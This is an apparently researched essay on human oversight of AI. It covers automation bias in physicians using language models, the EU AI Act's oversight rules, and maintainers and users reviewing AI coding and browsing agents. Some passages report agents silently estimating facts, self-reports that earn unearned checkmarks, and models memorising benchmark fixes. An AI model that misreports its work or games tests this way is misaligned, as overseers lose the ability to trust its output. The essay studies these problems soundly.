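In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Every physician got wrong recommendations in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

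The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families, so it gave the physicians a second check as well as a reminder to be careful, much as a hurricane forecaster compares models that make different mistakes. Other models may recognise an error that a researcher planted in ChatGPT's answer more easily than one that ChatGPT makes by itself, if they learned from similar text and share the mistake. The trial tested the traffic light together with the general accuracy figure, so it can't show which of them helped. The heart-sound experiment gives some reason to doubt that the general figure helped, because the physicians there had one too, and it was out of date by the second set of recordings.

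Outside such trials, wrong advice is rarer and doctors have more information. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted an incorrect automated reading of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases and rejected it in the rest. Patients still received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial with real patients in which specialists could see a chatbot's assessments. Their clinical notes could not be reliably distinguished from those of specialists without the chatbot, which suggests that they were not copying from it. But the trial did not include deliberately wrong assessments, so it doesn't show whether the specialists would have caught an error.

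### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about the operators of factories and power plants. Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People keep a skill by using it, so an operator who has only watched for years will be out of practice when she has to take control, in unusual conditions that may call for more skill than the ordinary work. Watching is also hard, because people cannot pay close attention for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

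Automation can reduce *d* in the earlier formula just when a failure makes *d* matter most. The heart-sound experiment lasted one session, so it could not test this.

The medical evidence people cite most often is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight such growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

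Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, but its cause is uncertain. Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without the software, and no group of centres went without it, so anything else that changed over those months could be responsible. The patients may have differed. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done thousands of these examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a habit that could wear off after a while without it.

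Either explanation would concern a hospital whose software stopped working, but the remedies differ. Doctors need regular practice without the software if they are losing skill, or fewer patients per day if the cause is workload. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring physicians to judge each case before they see the AI's answer may help preserve their skill, though it takes longer. That would be a reason to keep this requirement even if it doesn't catch more errors right away.

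### The argument for leaving the doctor out

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, extends these findings. It argues that AI alone will probably give better care than doctors, with or without AI, in tasks such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing a treatment. Once the AI is consistently better, the paper argues, a doctor who stays to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. The paper predicts that such systems will be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

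Their reasons are the split in the 2024 meta-analysis, the loss of skill, and algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Medical Economics notes that chess followed a similar course. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed the best teams of people and programs.

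A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* shows how much benefit can be lost. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Two of the JAMA essay's four writers have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company that treats patients online with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their interest is a reason to look at how the comparisons were set up, though not to reject the argument. In one comparison, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few doctors do in practice.

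John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects that many of the studies are simulations and that not all of them support the claim, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. This objection is well supported. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) also finds that most comparisons use written cases and don't establish safety in real care, and the JAMA writers acknowledge this. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte also doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, though what patients want may change.

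In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji makes the more general criticism that most of the studies measure steps in care, such as whether a diagnosis is right, and that better steps don't always make patients healthier. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often as before. The trial shows that a high score on a written case doesn't guarantee a benefit to patients. It doesn't show what AI alone would have achieved, because the clinicians made the decisions with the AI's help.

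Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, whose book prompted the essay, agrees with much of it. He accepts that AI will often do better than doctors when it is given well-chosen facts, and that doctors may get in the way. But he argues that patients don't usually know which facts matter, and cites an Oxford study in which members of the public who used AI did much worse than AI that received written cases. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who say that the Oxford participants were describing somebody else's illness and might leave out that a headache was the worst of the patient's life. But the patients in one study they favour, of a Google system called AMIE, were actors, so that evidence has a similar weakness.

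A study of 461 real visits gives them a better example. An AI questioned the patients by online chat and recommended treatment. The physicians could see the AI's recommendations, but their own were still worse. The study answers the objection that AI does well only on tidy written cases, but it doesn't answer Ranji's objection, because it compared recommendations rather than the patients' outcomes.

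Wachter also thinks that the essay neglects what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He compares them with doormen, who still work in buildings with automatic doors because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doctor in the loop, unlike keeping a doorman, may lead to deaths. The disagreement is partly about who makes the final decision. A doctor could give a patient bad news and talk through the options without having the power to change the AI's diagnosis. Vinay Prasad, another physician, concedes that doctors who override AI may eventually make outcomes worse.

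If a model is right 99% of the time, the JAMA article is probably correct that routine correction by ordinary reviewers would do more harm than good, at least when all errors matter about equally. But the argument also depends on the model staying that accurate, and on somebody noticing if it doesn't. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI's accuracy fell to zero, and more than half of the last recordings got the right label only because of the physicians' answers.

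Still, having physicians review every case is an inefficient way to guard against a breakdown. Their review lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points when the AI worked well and raised it by 58 when the AI failed completely. If a system switched between those two states, it would have to be broken more than about 13% of the time before review improved accuracy overall, and no hospital should keep using such a system. A hospital could instead have physicians judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, then count how often their answers differ from the AI's. This would leave the AI's correct outputs unchanged, reveal a serious decline within a few hundred cases, and give the physicians some practice.

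## The European rule that people must be able to overrule high-risk systems

A hospital that left the doctor out, as the JAMA essay recommends, would eventually have to deal with the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them, overrule them and switch them off. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Some high-risk systems are products such as medical devices, or safety-related parts of them. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act, including choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits, so Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have qualified.

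The amount of oversight the rule requires depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system works. A person does not have to review every output, although people sometimes read the rule that way. A bank that lets software approve small loans might comply by having an employee watch the results and step in when something looks wrong. How much monitoring would be enough is still uncertain.

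### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision that takes in the 2026 amendments, lists what a high-risk system must enable its reviewers to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of explanation tools where these exist
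- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

Developers can build the last two into the software, and an inspector can easily check that they work. The first three depend on what reviewers notice and understand, which is much harder to guarantee. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment missed the AI's decline, and neither training nor explanations have reliably solved this problem.

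Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A developer could therefore warn about automation bias in the manual, add an explanation panel and arguably comply, without helping anyone catch more errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, by which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. To show that it meets this standard, a company would have to compare results with and without its reviewers, which few organisations do.

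Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a stadium scans 100,000 visitors to find ten banned fans. The system recognises nine of them and wrongly matches 0.1% of everybody else, or about 100 people. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both confirm about one of the 100. If the same lookalikes fool them both, they could both confirm as many as ten. The second check also loses some correct matches. If each checker confirms 90% of those, and their mistakes are again unrelated, they will both confirm about seven of the nine.

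A false match can do some of the worst damage in policing, migration, border control and asylum, but the two-person rule does not apply in these areas if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### One loan application

Most of the Act's duties fall on two organisations. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a software company, and the model gives a loan applicant a score just below the bank's threshold. The score is low because a credit agency has recorded an unpaid bill that belongs to somebody else with the same name.

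The software company's duties begin before the sale. Under Article 10, its training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The company must also check the data for biases and gaps. Lenders' records have a large gap, because nobody knows whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The repayment labels are selective in the same way as Amsterdam's, and adding more records of approved loans would not fill the gap.

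To check whether the model treats ethnic groups equally, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law normally protects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use this information if no other data would be sufficient. They must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Omnibus extends the exception to deployers, so the bank could run the same check on its own customers, though the exception doesn't require it to.

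Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must state in the instructions the level and the measure used, but the law sets no minimum. A provider could truthfully report an AUROC that the system would never reach on the bank's own customers, just as hospitals found that Epic's first sepsis model did worse on their patients than Epic had reported.

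The bank's duties come from Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full.

| Stage | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Software company | Check the data, state the accuracy, and build in ways to override and stop the model |
| Before use | Bank | Assign reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| When somebody applies | Bank | Tell the applicant about the system, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
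| At the decision | Loan officer | Use her authority to accept or reject the score |
| Afterwards | Bank | Keep the logs for at least six months, monitor the model, and suspend it and report it if it appears to present a risk |

An employer that used AI to choose between job applicants would have much the same duties. Before using a high-risk system on existing staff, for example to decide promotions, it would also have to inform them and their representatives. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law.

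Even if everybody in the table did their job, the applicant could still lose the loan because a stranger's bill was wrongly in their record. The model may be as accurate as the manual states, but the loan officer has no reason to suspect a wrong record, because the low score it causes looks like any other. The applicant would recognise the mistake at once if they saw it, but a notice that the bank uses AI wouldn't reveal it. Article 86 of the Act partly addresses this by letting people ask for the main elements of a decision and the AI's role in it to be explained.

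A company can also give a reviewer the right powers and still make her job nearly impossible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own actions (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Articles 14 and 26 cover the first two in some detail, but include little more than the word "support" on the other two.

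Faas and colleagues asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. The researchers told them that university regulations required a person to check the grades, and gave them 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know what their role was and where the AI was weak, so that they could concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were small and recorded participants' experiences, not how many errors they caught, but a loan officer with a queue of applications could easily face the same problem.

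### When the duties begin

Nobody has to comply with these four articles yet. They were due to apply to listed uses such as credit and hiring from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and some national authorities were late. For AI in products such as medical devices, including much of the software that reads mammograms, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

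Older systems may be exempt for much longer. The duties will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If the software company first sells its credit model in November 2027, banks can keep buying and using the same model for years without meeting the new requirements. This oddly encourages the company not to update the model, although a model that isn't updated is more likely to go wrong as borrowers and the economy change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

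The requirements for products may also become lighter. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where companies can set aside parts of Articles 9 to 15, including the one on human oversight, because product safety law already gives equal protection.

The Commission must also publish guidelines on how to apply these articles. In May 2026 it issued the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), which help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. In the general principles, the Commission promises later guidelines on the requirements themselves. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14.

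### When a credit score is itself the decision

Europeans have had an older, narrower right since 2018 under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan can. A company may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the outcome and demand that somebody at the company intervene.

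Because of the word "solely", a company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. But European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision.

A harder case arises when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for an applicant known in court papers as OQ, and the bank refused the loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that heard the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

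The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained a formula it had never seen. In 2025 the Court added, in an Austrian case about a refused mobile phone contract, that a company must explain clearly how it used a person's data to reach a result, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. Such an explanation could have shown the loan applicant the unpaid bill.

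Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person has real influence over a decision, but adding a reviewer does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines state this explicitly, on the grounds that a reviewer does not change what the system is for.

The AI Act's approach seems better, because the GDPR can give a bank that wants to avoid Article 22 a reason to make its officers depart from the score more often, whether or not their changes are improvements. The GDPR's rights to intervene and object are still useful. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that companies can draw on the GDPR when planning how to oversee AI.

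The Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it in a separate bill. The new wording would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Whether a company can rely on the contract exception may therefore depend on which wording is in force.

### Professionals given discriminatory advice

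The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some got recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated.

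The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

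An invented example shows why overriding is not enough by itself. Suppose a system recommends 60% of male applicants and 40% of equally qualified women, and reviewers reverse one recommendation in five regardless of sex. Then 56% of the men and 44% of the women succeed. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, but only because the reviewers reversed sound recommendations as often as unfair ones. Closing the gap this way would require reversing half of all recommendations, which would give every applicant a 50% chance whatever the system recommended.

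Even a reviewer who wants to be fair has trouble seeing a model's bias, because she sees one applicant at a time. Any single rejection may have a legitimate reason, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of outcomes. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor results over many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. The experiment tested only real-time oversight, and it can't reproduce a job in which people work with the same system for years. But it is a strong reason not to rely on loan officers or recruiters to correct a biased model, and it suggests that making the model fairer would do more good.

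### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), published before the Act became law, Ben Green examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues, first, that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and add their own biases.

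He also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An official who would hesitate to buy a flawed system may go ahead if a caseworker will have the last word. The rule then makes the system look legitimate without making it better. When the system harms somebody, the vendor and the agency can blame the caseworker for not catching the mistake.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", the title of her 2019 essay. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. They were blamed in much of the public discussion,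 though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

Green proposes requiring institutions to justify a system before anyone uses it. An agency would first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted something similar when it objected to scoring every applicant. The city had no evidence from a live trial until its pilot.

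The AI Act is less vulnerable to this criticism than a policy that simply puts a person in charge. Lawmakers intended Article 14 mainly for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The Act also places its duties on providers and deployers, so a regulator would fine the bank and not the loan officer, although the bank could still blame her. Article 27 requires public bodies, and companies that use AI to score credit, to assess a system's likely effects on people's rights and describe how human oversight will work before they start using it.

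But the Act requires much less than Green proposed. Article 27 does not require evidence that the oversight works, and nobody has to approve the assessment. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently require a check by an outside body before sale. Providers of credit and hiring systems certify their own products. A bank could meet every formal requirement with reviewers who catch almost nothing. Gaube and colleagues warn about this outcome, in which people carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

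### What a responsible person can do

Despite these results, defenders of a human role can argue that a reviewer can answer for decisions and act on complaints, even if she is no more accurate than the model. An applicant can ask a named loan officer why she refused, and a court can question her under oath. If the applicant explains that an unpaid bill belongs to somebody else, she can correct the record. If ten applicants make the same complaint, she can ask for the system to be switched off. Software could do parts of this, such as collecting complaints, but it can't be held responsible for a decision, whereas the officer can lose her job over one.

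This argument supports human involvement only when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to make a different decision. Without these, she cannot answer for the decision, and her name on the letter gives the applicant little more than somebody to blame. Green's criticism and this defence therefore have more in common than they seem to, since both are arguments against having a reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen.

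The defence also supports handling objections well more than it supports reviewing every case. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a year. If its officers spend three minutes on each, they could do little more than read the score, and the work would take 500 hours. If 3% of applicants object, the same 500 hours would allow 100 minutes for each objection, enough to telephone the applicant and trace a wrong record.

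Objections would still leave many mistakes undetected. Some people don't know that they can object, or lack the time or language skills to do it. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know who else applied, so she can't tell whether the system has treated women worse than men. The employer would have to compare outcomes across all its applicants to find out, and somebody would need the authority to stop the system if the comparison showed that women had been treated worse.

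## AI-written code that passes its tests and is then reviewed by people

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself. Unlike a loan officer, who reviews one score at a time, someone who reviews an agent's work may have to read hundreds of lines of code and decide whether they belong in a product that other people depend on. The reviewer usually has no single right answer to compare the code with, because most programming problems have several solutions.

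On most software teams, a programmer, or now an AI agent, submits a proposed change, known as a pull request. Automated tests run on it, and then a colleague reads it and either asks for corrections or merges it into the main code. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, maintainers make this decision.

### How tests score a change

SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading measure of AI coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the maintainers fixed it. The model then writes its own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two sets of tests that score it:

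- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved.
- Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass, which suggests that the change has not broken anything else.

A change succeeds only if it passes both sets.

Suppose a program that averages a list of prices crashes when the list is empty, and the maintainers want it to return zero instead. An agent could make the program return zero after any error. The program would pass the fail-to-pass test, which tries an empty list, and the pass-to-pass tests, which try ordinary lists. But if somebody typed a word among the prices, the program would now return zero instead of stopping with an error. No test covers that case, but a maintainer who read the change would probably notice the problem.

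Tests also don't measure whether other programmers can understand the code or whether it follows the project's conventions. This matters because somebody will have to change the code later.

### What maintainers accepted

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human judgement. In 2025, its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 large tasks, for which the human solutions averaged over 500 lines. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a stronger comparison, in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects judged 296 changes by five models. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were much smaller than the 2025 tasks, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines.

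METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, though they may sometimes have guessed from its style. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, and these reviewers also lacked some of their usual automated tools. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

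On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points above them after it. The underlying averages follow from those two figures. If *p* is the share of problems on which a model passed the tests and *m* the share on which a maintainer accepted its work, then

*p* − *m* = 34.9 and *p* − *m* / 0.68 = 24.2, so *m* ≈ 23 and *p* ≈ 58.

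| | Passed the tests | Accepted by a maintainer | Accepted, as a share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 39% |
| Models, adjusted | 58% | 33% | 58% |
| Human-written changes | 100% | 68% | 68% |

Passing the tests had a positive predictive value of 39% for acceptance by a maintainer, or 58% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass.

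Some of the rejected changes had bad style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem, even though they had passed tests meant to check that. The result was similar when METR counted any change that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so the rejections were not just about finishing touches.

The models were at a disadvantage in the comparison because each had a single attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR says that better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. It also helped the models that METR asked the maintainers to ignore whether a change included proper tests.

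The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments can greatly affect estimates of what a model can do. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was roughly 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, and roughly eight minutes if it meant satisfying the maintainers. METR thinks the gap also makes it less surprising that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in its early 2025 study. The best models at the time could pass the tests on 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems.

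### Correct changes that failed the tests

Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to measure its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

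According to The Decoder, some of the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and others checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI's later article *Separating signal from noise* explains that this happens because the people who wrote the tests wanted to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with its author, and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

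The Decoder wrongly applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

METR had found much less of this kind of error. Its maintainers looked at 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of those problems. METR did not choose these changes at random, so the two results may differ because they come from different kinds of problem. The 82 faulty problems could account for at most 27% of the failures of a weak model that fails 300 of the 500 problems, but up to 82% for a strong model that fails only 100. As models improve, faulty problems may therefore cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

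Faulty tests also limit the score a model can reach without having seen the original solutions. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every solution except the original one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the originals would score about 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own GPT-5.2, had memorised some of the original fixes, presumably because their training data included them. A model that has memorised a fix can pass even an unfair test, so a higher score might come from memorising more fixes.

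A benchmark could give the right overall pass rate by failing as many good changes as it passed bad ones, but a team deciding whether to merge a particular change would still need someone to read it.

### Twice as many changes to review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied human code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

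The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

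The company's total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level because it also had more active developers, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. Combining the human shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what people did:

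| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

So people commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found it good, or may not have read it at all, and the records don't show which.

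The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of changes merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He et al. call "essentially flat", though the share not merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, in which a developer undoes an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all changes. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

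This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI had filled the product with obvious faults, developers would have had to undo many more changes. But the merge rate is a poor measure of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and developers revert a change only after somebody has noticed a fault and traced it to that change. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, four of them faulty, and people notice and revert two. Later the team makes 300 changes a month, 24 of them faulty, and people are busier and notice and revert only six. The revert rate is 2% both times, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from two to 18. He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain, and they don't rule out hidden harm of this kind.

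The study also suggests that maintainers may accept more code from newer models. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. By April 2026 the company had access to two later generations, its own label marked about 90% of changes as AI-written, and it was still merging most of them. Its developers could instruct the agents and correct their work, and its reviewers may have been less strict than METR's maintainers, so the 85% can't be compared directly with METR's figures. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that maintainers would still reject half of what the best models produce. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than acceptance, but that trend disappeared when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

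Open-source projects differ in how closely they review AI-written changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests it came from a few very prolific people. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

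The changes that get the least review may also come from the people who know the code least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the open-source changes that people made with AI came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. Projects approved these contributors' AI-written changes faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true of changes written without AI. Projects may have given these contributors easier tasks, a possibility the paper recommends studying. But if the tasks were similar, the projects were reviewing less where review was needed more. The Swedish screening trial, by contrast, used a measure of risk to decide which scans needed a second reader.

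### Checking an agent's steps

A reviewer who can't check everything an agent produces might instead look at how the agent did the work. Many agents keep a log of their plans, actions and reasons. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find mistakes with such a log. They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

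In the first study, participants gave the agent everyday tasks and could watch and correct it. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

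The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart of the plan won't show that mistake.

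For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
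| Time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display improved accuracy by two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just larger than chance would readily explain. That confidence may have come from the green tick beside each requirement the agent had supposedly met. The ticks relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly logged as complete still got a tick. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to check something other than that account, such as the aquarium's website. Participants were free to do this, but several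 said they wouldn't make the effort in everyday use.

### How agents may weaken their reviewers

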